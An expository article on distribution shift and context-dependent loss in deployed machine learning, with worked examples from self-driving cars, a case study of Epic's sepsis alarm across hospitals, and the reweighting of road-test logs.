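# Distribution shift and context-dependent objectives in deployed machine learning systems

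## The data and the objective a model is trained on

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a machine learning model was trained on and that of the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained on one hospital's patients can do badly at another hospital where patients are older. A context-dependent objective is one whose goals, weights or priorities depend on the situation or the user. If the right objective depends on context, a model with one fixed objective can receive exactly the data its developers expected and still do the wrong thing for its user. Both problems can look the same from outside, since in each case the model does well in tests and badly in use. More data may fix distribution shift, but it usually won't fix the objective, because examples of the world don't show what a particular user would prefer.

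Telling them apart takes a little notation. In the simplest setting a model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). For a car, x might be a camera image and the output the kind of object in it, or the manoeuvre to make next. The developer, meaning whoever trains the model, settles two things before training starts. One is a body of examples, each an input x with its correct output y. Statisticians treat these as draws from a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives how often each input occurs together with each output. The other is a loss ℓ(f(x), y), a number for how bad it is to answer f(x) when the right answer is y. Training searches for the f with the lowest average loss on the examples. That average stands in for the quantity of real interest, the risk under P, which is the expected loss on a fresh draw:

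R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

With enough examples, the average loss on the training data comes close to the risk. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) point out a second, less noticed assumption, that the person who trains the model also uses it, or at least wants the same thing as the person who does. In their example, an engineer builds a model for medical software from European hospital data, without knowing which doctors will use it or where. The doctor is the operator, who uses the model and bears or answers for its errors. The engineer has chosen both the data distribution P and the loss ℓ on the doctor's behalf.

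### Why a low training risk promises nothing by itself

Call the distribution in use Q. What the operator lives with is R_Q(f), the same expected loss with (x, y) drawn from Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where Δ(f) is the price of the change from P to Q. As it stands this is bookkeeping, since Δ is whatever makes the two sides equal. The question is whether anything keeps Δ small, and Zhao gives a short proof that nothing does unless one assumes some link between P and Q.

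Suppose a fifth of the inputs a model receives in deployment never occur under the training distribution P. Suppose also that the task is yes-or-no, and that two possible worlds agree on every training example but have opposite correct answers on the unseen inputs. The developer receives the same data in both worlds and so ships the same model, which is right about each unseen input in one world and wrong about it in the other. Across the two worlds, its errors on those inputs add up to a fifth of all deployment cases. In at least one world, it therefore errs on a tenth or more of all cases, even if its risk under P is zero. More training data from P would not lower this bound, because it would contain none of the unseen inputs.

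According to Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, the field starts from the premise that out-of-distribution generalization is impossible without assumptions. Researchers therefore look for assumptions that roughly hold in practice and are strong enough for some algorithm to exploit.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, limit how sharply the model and the loss can vary, assuming that a small change in the input or the label changes the loss by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The risk under Q is then at most the risk under P, plus a multiple of the distance between the two sets of inputs, plus a multiple of the difference between the labels that P and Q attach to neighbouring inputs. Chen and Xia tested this on a public contest in which thousands of entrants had struggled to predict the heat stability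 of enzymes from unfamiliar families. They fitted a model to 60 families, tested it on 120 others, and traced the failure to the difference in labels. Estimating that difference requires labelled data from Q, and a developer who already had such data would hardly need to forecast the risk, so the bound seems more useful for explaining a failure than for ruling one out.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects impossibility results for a learner that has labelled data from P but only unlabelled data from Q. Such a learner can fail even when every input has the same correct answer under both distributions and one model available to it would do well on both. It also needs the two input distributions to be close.

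### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each output is given the input. P(y) and P(x | y) are the same quantities with input and output swapped. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper about software that tracks what students know, gives the usual classification of distribution shifts, based on which factor changes and which stays the same.

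In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. As a hypothetical case, suppose a model errs on 1% of day images and 30% of night images, and night images make up 2% of the training data. Its risk under P is about 1.6%. In a fleet that operates at night half the time, the same model's risk is 15.5%, even though its output for any given image has not changed.

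Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, report that dense fog, changes in brightness and sensor noise also sharply degrade models that go straight from sensor data to a planned path. Their method adjusts about 0.11% of a model's parameters during the drive, using only unlabelled data, and on average it reversed 30% of the increase in collision rate.

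If the training set held no night images, P contains no information about the right output for a night image, and the claim that P(y | x) stays the same is an assumption about images nobody labelled. Older measures of a change in P(y | x) are undefined when the inputs in use fall outside the range of the training inputs, so Chen and Xia devised a replacement that compares each input with its nearest counterparts.

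In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a self-driving car moves from a city where 10% of two-wheelers are bicycles and the rest are scooters to a city where half are bicycles. Both kinds of vehicle look the same as before, but one bicycle in ten and one scooter in fifty produce the same ambiguous blur on camera. The blur is a bicycle with probability 0.36 in the first city and 0.83 in the second. A model trained in the first city will therefore call the blur a scooter in the second and usually be wrong. Label shift thus changes P(y | x) as well, but the change can be calculated from the class proportions, so an operator who knows the new proportions can correct for them without retraining the model.

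In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different output. Counting inputs or outcomes would not reveal this change. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) notes that a right turn on a red light is acceptable in San Francisco but not in New York City. A car may therefore need to act differently at two junctions that look the same, with the same red light and empty crossing. A fix like that of Fang and colleagues would not help here, because it relies on the model's own confidence and the car's recent motion, neither of which contains information about the local law.

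*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) measures how current models handle such differences. It tests models that take in both images and text on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes from six countries, without naming the country. For every openly available model, accuracy on the same type of task varied by tens of percentage points between countries. Most errors came from not knowing the local rule, and relatively few from misreading the image. Giving the models the right rule closed much of the gap, but giving them the wrong country's rule greatly reduced accuracy, because they followed whatever rule they received without checking it against the scene.

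A change of setting seldom involves only one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues classify an American car imported to Britain as a case of covariate shift because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ, but the car also has to drive on the other side of the road. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats covariate shift and label shift as special cases of a broader family, in which Q is P multiplied by one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. Any sequence of covariate and label shifts also belongs to this family.

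The classification also depends on what the input x includes. If x is only the camera image, the red-light rule is a concept shift between San Francisco and New York. If x also includes the car's position on a map, a single rule covers both cities: turning on red is allowed in San Francisco but not in New York. The shift is then a covariate shift, because a developer who collected data only in San Francisco has no inputs from New York. This second description suggests a repair, which is to give the model the car's position and train it on data from both cities.

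Δ(f) depends on f, so whether a shift does harm depends partly on what the model learned from its training data. Two simulation results on which side of the road to drive illustrate this. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows a policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, driving in Boston. It stays on the left and meets another vehicle head-on within four seconds, and by the end of the episode three of the four vehicles it controls have collided. *TerraZero* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for a move in the other direction. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scores 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. *TerraZero* concludes that the policy learned to follow the lanes it is given rather than to always keep right. The comparison is loose, because the first result is a single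 illustrated episode and the two systems differ in many other ways.

### When the data stay the same and the loss differs

All three kinds of shift concern P and Q. The loss ℓ can be wrong while P and Q are identical.

Suppose a delivery van and a city bus drive the same street with the same camera and model. Something pale lies in the road, and the model assigns a 10% probability to it being a solid object and 90% to it being a plastic bag. Hitting a solid object carries a loss of 20 units for either vehicle. Braking hard for a bag carries a loss of 1 unit for the van and 5 for the bus, because the bus has standing passengers. For the van, braking has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and driving on has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it should brake. For the bus, braking hard has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and driving on still has an expected loss of 2, so it should not brake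 hard. A model that makes the right decision for the van therefore makes the wrong one for the bus, even though the street, image and probability are the same, and the developer could not discover this by collecting more footage.

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* treats the costs of errors and the frequencies of the classes as separate quantities, either of which may change after training or never have been known exactly. It proposes keeping a set of classifiers that contains the best one for any combination of the two. The distinction matters because a change in either can have the same effect. The bus's fivefold cost of false alarms shifts the braking threshold exactly as far as a fivefold fall in the odds of solid objects would. An engineer who knows only that a vehicle brakes too often therefore cannot tell whether the street has changed or the vehicle's error costs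 are set wrongly. The engineer can use the logs to find out how often solid objects occur, but has to ask the bus company what a needless stop costs.

A change of purpose may also change the data. Hodge and colleagues mention a hospital cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same building, and count the switch from one function to the other as a distribution shift because the two robots encounter different things. This is reasonable, but the robots would also have different objectives in the same corridor, and collecting corridor data would not correct that difference.

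### Average, worst case and the range between

Developers often know that a model will be used in several environments, which are settings that produce data, such as a hospital, a city or a season. The model has a risk in each environment, and the choice of how to combine these risks is also part of the objective.

The average-case objective minimises the mean risk over the training environments. Arjovsky argues that essentially nothing is better if future environments come from the same pool as the training ones, the average is what one cares about, and one knows nothing else. The worst-case objective minimises the highest risk over a stated set of environments, groups or distributions. It requires no assumption about which environments are likely, but one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, and two models with the same risk in that environment then count as equal even if one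 is far worse everywhere else. Zhao observes that too large a set makes the objective impossible because it includes environments with arbitrary labels, while too small a set may leave out the shift that occurs.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, a measure familiar from finance, covers the ground between them. At level λ it is the mean risk over the worst share 1−λ of environments, so λ = 0 gives the average and λ near 1 the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in this notation is

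CVaR_λ(Z) = min over t of { t + E[(Z − t)₊] / (1 − λ) },

where Z is the risk in an environment picked at random and (Z − t)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Singh and colleagues prefer it to letting people set a free weight for each environment, because an operator with free weights may put them on the environments that are easiest to get right.

A small example shows how much turns on the choice. Two models are on offer for three equally likely sites.

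| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at site 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Risk at site 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Risk at site 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average (λ = 0) | 0.167 | 0.217 |
| CVaR at λ = 1/3 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Worst case (λ of 2/3 or more) | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Model A does better on average, but model B does better in the worst case. At λ = 1/3, the objective averages over the worst two of the three sites, which gives (0.05 + 0.40)/2 for A and (0.20 + 0.25)/2 for B, a tie at 0.225. A is preferred at lower values of λ and B at higher values. Two developers with the same data and the same pair of models can therefore choose different values of λ and disagree about which model to ship, without either making a statistical mistake.

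An operator's regret is how much worse a model does, by the operator's own objective, than the best model for that objective. If A and B are the only models available, the regret is 0.05 for an operator who cares about the average and receives B, and 0.15 for one who cares about the worst case and receives A. Developers have methods for training towards the worst case, and some models let the operator set λ when using them.

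The average gives each of the three known sites a weight of one third, CVaR at λ = 1/3 gives one half to each of the two worst, and the worst case gives all the weight to the worst one. None of these objectives includes a fourth site. More generally, Arjovsky proves that, under technical conditions, the solutions of worst-case training are also stationary points of some weighted average of the training risks. Arjovsky also gives an example in which the outcome has one dependable cause and itself affects a second variable, with strength 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The second variable is the better predictor in both, so average-case and worst-case training both rely on it. Their predictions are therefore extremely inaccurate in a new environment where the strength is −200, even though worst-case training guards against the worst of the training environments.

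If the operator knows that the site is the first, the choice no longer depends on attitude to risk. A has a risk of 0.05 there and B has 0.20, so an operator who uses B, perhaps because a cautious developer shipped the model with the lower worst-case risk, takes on 0.15 more risk with no benefit. If the operators at all three sites know where they are and can choose, they choose A, A and B respectively. The average risk falls to 0.117, lower than with either model at all three sites, and the highest risk is 0.25, the same as B's. The gain comes entirely from each operator knowing which site they are at, which the developer did not know. It also depends on the operators being right, since one who mistakes the third site for the first would choose A and have a risk of 0.40.

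When a deployed model fails, the first question is whether the world differed from the training data or the objective was wrong for the situation. The second is who could have known beforehand. Any developer can read the law on red lights before the car arrives. The fleet's schedule shows how much of the work is at night, and people at the bus company know about the discomfort of standing passengers, though no training set includes it. Nobody knows some facts about a new place until the model is running there.

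## A sepsis alarm moved between hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms fit many other illnesses, so hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, a major American supplier of electronic medical records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to give this warning.

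The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression. It multiplied each input by a fixed weight, added the results and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100. It used about 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses and medication orders, according to Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerted staff when it reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic developed the formula on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations. By 2021 it had 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

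### The test at Michigan Medicine

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, was not one of the three organisations. In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues there published a validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, describing it as the first independent one. They checked the model's scores from roughly 38,500 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019 against the 2,552 (7%) in which sepsis occurred.

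The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

The hospital sent alerts at a score of 6 or more, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. At that threshold the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

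Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the Michigan threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that in real time the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

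The point about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, but it does not affect the AUC, which compares patients' scores with one another and involves no threshold. A higher threshold would also have increased the share of missed cases, which was already two thirds. Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools data on more than 900,000 patients and reports an AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, with very large differences between sites.

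Epic has better evidence from a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, where some emergency patients received standard care and others received care with the model's warning displayed. Siwicki reports that patients with sepsis got antibiotics almost an hour sooner with the warning. A team of pharmacists and physicians responded to the alerts, so the trial tested the score together with the team's response. An alarm that ranks patients poorly can evidently still help if someone has the time and instructions to act on it.

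### What differed from the developer's data

One difference was the definition of sepsis. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign in different ways, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh described Epic's analysis as based on a different definition, not as wrong. A change in definition is a concept shift for the model, even if the patients are exactly alike.

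The choice of sepsis definition can have a large effect on a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's later version of the model against three standard definitions, using the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, each time. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, sepsis occurred in 2.9% of encounters and the model's AUC was 0.89. Under the definition for public health surveillance, the rate was 2.0% and the AUC was 0.85. Under the definition for federal quality reporting, the rate was 1.2% and the AUC was 0.94.

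Another difference was the time at which the score rose. Medication orders were among the inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the score by doing so. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the original model's accuracy came after such orders. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and computed the AUC from each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, which they moved earlier and earlier:

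| Scores included | AUC | Share of septic patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those also before any test or treatment for suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, clinicians had ordered such a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Some of the fall may reflect how little data the record holds early in a stay. But the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suspects that parts of the record reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

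The objective is as much at fault here as the data. Epic's labels rewarded a model for recognising sepsis when clinicians did, which a model can do well by picking up their orders. The hospital wanted to find patients whom nobody had yet suspected. Better labels only partly solve this problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and would have started antibiotics on average 7 hours before the onset time that Sepsis-3 assigns, so a model that warned four hours before that onset would, on average, alert them three hours after they would have started treatment.

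The mix of patients also differed between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the original model did worse where sepsis was more frequent and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

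The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. Nobody checked how many of the extra alerts were correct. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020.

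### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, uses Sepsis-3 as its label, and lets a hospital refit the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each refitted the model before switching it on. To compare the systems, Wong and colleagues found the score at which the alarm caught 60% of septic patients.

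| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The original model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. The revised model did better at every site and every threshold. It also depends much less on clinicians having already acted. When Wong and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues report no loss under Sepsis-3 from excluding scores after blood cultures and antibiotics, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they define Sepsis-3 onset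 as the time of the culture or the antibiotics. When they excluded scores after the first lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

Because all four systems had refitted the model, their results do not show how it performs as delivered. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted version on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86, within the range of the refitted models. That figure uses one score per hospitalisation, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Ward staff don't know when onset will be, and they have to decide about each alert as it arrives.

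When Tuttle and colleagues instead evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for alert overload, lowered the AUC further, to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over a 12-hour horizon. Part of the difference may be due to the Tufts method, which is a harder test because it compares only patients at the same point in their stay.

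The revised model ranks patients far better than the original did, but its accuracy varies a good deal between hospitals, and most of its alerts are still false. None of these three studies measured whether the model improved patient outcomes. Epic says, in a statement to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the criticism mostly concerns first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and adapt the current model locally.

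### What a false alarm costs

Epic's remark that different staff need different thresholds concerns the objective. Refitting the model to local patients does not settle which threshold each group needs, but a short derivation shows what would.

Let p be the probability that a patient is developing sepsis. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm (FP stands for false positive), such as a nurse's time and perhaps unnecessary antibiotics. Let c_FN be the cost of a missed case (a false negative), compared with having caught it. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) c_FP. Silence is wrong with probability p and has an expected cost of p c_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when

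(1 − p) c_FP < p c_FN, which rearranges to p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose a transplant ward, whose patients have weak immune systems, treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Its alarm threshold is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. An orthopaedic ward that uses a ratio of four to one has a threshold of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. If a patient's probability of sepsis is 0.15, the alarm should sound in the transplant ward, because the expected loss is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 without an alert and 0.85 with one. It should stay silent in the orthopaedic ward, where the expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 without an alert and still 0.85 with one.

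If the developer sets a compromise threshold of 0.15 for everyone, both wards do worse on some patients. The transplant ward gets no alert for a patient with a risk of 0.12. The expected loss is 1.08, compared with 0.88 if there had been an alert, so the regret is 0.20. The orthopaedic ward gets an alert for a patient with a risk of 0.18, and its regret is 0.10.

The harm from a missed alert, c_FN, also depends on the care a patient has already received. Once the patient is on antibiotics, a missed alert does no harm, so c_FN is zero. The threshold then rises to 1, which means no alert is worth sending. By this rule, the correct predictions that Kamran and colleagues found late in the stay had little or no value, even if they raised the AUC.

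The rule is hard to apply in practice because it needs a probability, and Epic's score is not one. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could end up with a very different alarm. To use the rule, a hospital would first have to find out what share of its own past patients with a given score went on to develop sepsis.

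### When sepsis is rarer than in the training data

Now suppose a model does give correct probabilities at a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, and a second hospital, where the rate is 2%, adopts it unchanged. These rates are close to the extremes in the four-system study. The model gives a patient at the second hospital a score of 0.20. If the difference is purely a label shift, meaning that patients who develop sepsis look the same at both hospitals and so do patients who don't, the second hospital can correct the score with Bayes' rule.

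The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability of sepsis divided by the probability of no sepsis. A score of 0.20 means odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. At the original hospital, the odds before anything is known about a patient are 0.07/0.93 = 0.075. The patient's test results and vital signs have multiplied the odds by 0.25/0.075, or about 3.3. This factor is how many times more common such findings are among septic patients than among others, and it stays the same under label shift.

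At the new hospital the starting odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplied by 3.3 they become 0.068, which is a probability of 0.068/1.068, or about 0.06. As a single formula, with π for the old frequency of sepsis and π′ for the new one,

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

In a ward with an alert threshold of 0.10, the uncorrected score of 0.20 triggers an alert, but the corrected score of 0.06 does not. The ward could make the same decisions by leaving the scores uncorrected and raising its threshold to 0.29. Either way, the only new number it needs is the local frequency of sepsis.

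The correction fails when the patients within each group change. Comparing AUCs is a simple check for this, because label shift alone does not alter how either group scores and so leaves the AUC unchanged. The original Epic model used the same weights everywhere, but its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, so correcting for frequency would not have been enough. At a referral centre full of very sick people, patients without sepsis look more like those with it, and the factor of 3.3 would be too high.

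The assumption can fail even when an alarm moves between departments. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, compared with 38% in its intensive care unit. Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so the real difference could be larger or smaller. But lactate was the only variable with a significant association in all nine departments.

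Changing the definition of sepsis causes a subtler failure. At Mass General Brigham, the frequency of sepsis in the same patients fell from 2.9% under one definition to 1.2% under another. Applying the formula to these two percentages would scale every patient's odds down by the same factor. That would be right only if the cases that dropped out were a random sample of the septic patients, and the rise in AUC from 0.89 to 0.94 suggests that they were not. The unit of counting must also match, so a frequency per hospitalisation cannot be used to correct a probability that refers to the next eight hours.

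### Net benefit

The AUC takes no account of costs, so it cannot tell a ward which of two alarms to buy. Decision curve analysis can. It starts from the ward's threshold t, which already expresses the ward's costs, since t/(1 − t) equals c_FP/c_FN. Among N patients, if TP is the number of correct alerts and FP the number of false ones, then

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

Net benefit is the number of cases caught per patient, minus the false alarms converted into the same unit. An alarm that never sounds has a net benefit of zero. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the curves for alerting on nobody and on everybody. Each user reads it at their own threshold.

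Two hypothetical alarms monitor the same 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis. The sensitive alarm catches 50 cases and gives 180 false alerts, while the strict one catches 35 and gives 70. In the transplant ward, nine false alarms do as much harm as one missed case, so the sensitive alarm has a net benefit of 50 − 180/9 = 30 per 1,000 patients and the strict one about 27. In the orthopaedic ward, four false alarms do that much harm, so the net benefits are 50 − 180/4 = 5 and 35 − 70/4 = 17.5. The transplant ward should therefore choose the sensitive alarm and the orthopaedic ward the strict one. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, however, the revised version of Epic's model was better than the original at every threshold, so both wards would choose it.

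The value of even the better version depends on the ward. Dutta and colleagues plotted its decision curves and found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms matter little. No more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any score.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2021 results from Michigan. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, the original model gave about 22 correct alerts and 159 false ones. With the transplant ward's weighting of missed cases against false alarms, that is a net benefit of about 4 per 1,000, slightly better than no alarm. With the orthopaedic ward's weighting, it is about −18. Both figures count every septic patient the alarm flagged as a gain, including those whom doctors were already treating. Epic counted 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, or about 5 per 1,000. If only they count as a gain, and alerts about patients already under treatment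 count as harmless, the transplant ward's net benefit falls to about −13. For the alarm to have a positive net benefit there, a missed case would have to be more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

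## Road tests compared across changing traffic

A company that tests self-driving cars on public roads usually tests one software version in one month and the next version in another, in whatever traffic there is. If the results change, nobody knows whether the software or the traffic caused the change. A hospital comparing two sepsis alarms can avoid this problem by running both silently on the same patients. Replaying recorded traffic in a simulator doesn't solve it for cars, because the recorded vehicles can't react when the new software drives differently from the old.

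Suppose a test car brakes hard once per 100 km in ordinary traffic and five times per 100 km in traffic with cut-ins, where other vehicles move into the lane just ahead of it. In the first month, cut-in traffic makes up 20% of the distance, so the car brakes hard 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times per 100 km. In the second month the share is 40%, and the rate rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 with no change in the software.

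Now suppose that for the second month the company installs a new version that brakes hard 10% less often in both kinds of traffic. The rate is then 2.34, which is 30% higher than in the first month even though the new version is better in both kinds of traffic.

### Reweighting the first month

The fair comparison is between 2.34 and 2.6, the rate the old version would have had in the second month's traffic. The company can estimate the 2.6 from the first month's logs. Let x be a stretch of driving and g(x) the figure of interest, here the rate of hard braking. Let p(x) and q(x) be how often such a stretch occurs in the first and second months. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

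E_Q[g] = Σ q(x) g(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × g(x) = E_P[(q/p) g].

The average over the second month therefore equals a weighted average over the first, in which each stretch has the weight q(x)/p(x). Statisticians call this importance weighting. In the example, cut-in traffic has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and ordinary traffic has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted rate is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 × 5 = 2.6, which matches the average over the second month. The sepsis correction also used a ratio of frequencies, but it adjusted for a rarer outcome, while this one adjusts for a change in the inputs. The method assumes covariate shift, so g(x) must be the same in both months for the same software.

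*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, uses these weights to compare the company's cars with human drivers. It estimates how often people would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars do. The researchers divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weighted the human crashes in each cell by Waymo's share of miles there divided by the human share. In San Francisco, this raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. When Waymo's service was new and concentrated in the Sunset district, where people crash less, the same weighting lowered the human rate. Comparing Waymo with the ordinary city average would therefore have made its cars look too safe at first and not safe enough later. The cells are a crude category, though, and traffic within one cell can still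 differ in ways nobody measured.

### Finding what changed in the logs

Crash reports include a location, but raw driving logs have no ready-made categories. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, tried to derive categories from the logs. Their main data set has about 177,000 road-test segments, each 10 to 15 seconds long and involving a cut-in.

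A neural network first compresses each segment into 64 numbers. Its input is the movement of up to 128 other road users, the test car's own movement and the layout of the road. During training, it learns to reconstruct the movements from the 64 numbers and to predict quantities such as the time left before a collision. Segments with similar traffic get similar numbers.

A second network then uses the 64 numbers to predict which of two periods a segment comes from. This is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. If nothing has changed, the predictions are right half the time. The best possible accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two periods in the probability of any set of segments. In the hard-braking example, TV is 0.2, so the best accuracy is 60%, achieved by predicting "second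 month" for every cut-in. Lu and colleagues measured average accuracies of 53.4% for different weeks in one region and 66.5% for different regions in the same week.

When the accuracy is between roughly 51% and 60%, the method then looks for the source of the difference. It takes a segment's nearest neighbours among the compressed segments and counts how many come from each period. Since the sample has equal numbers from both periods, about half the neighbours should come from each. The method flags neighbourhoods where the split differs from half by more than chance would explain, after allowing for the number of neighbourhoods tested. In the flagged segments from two periods, the researchers found more cut-ins by large vehicles in the first and more U-turns in the second. They also found temporary roadworks that made the test car slow down and other vehicles cut in.

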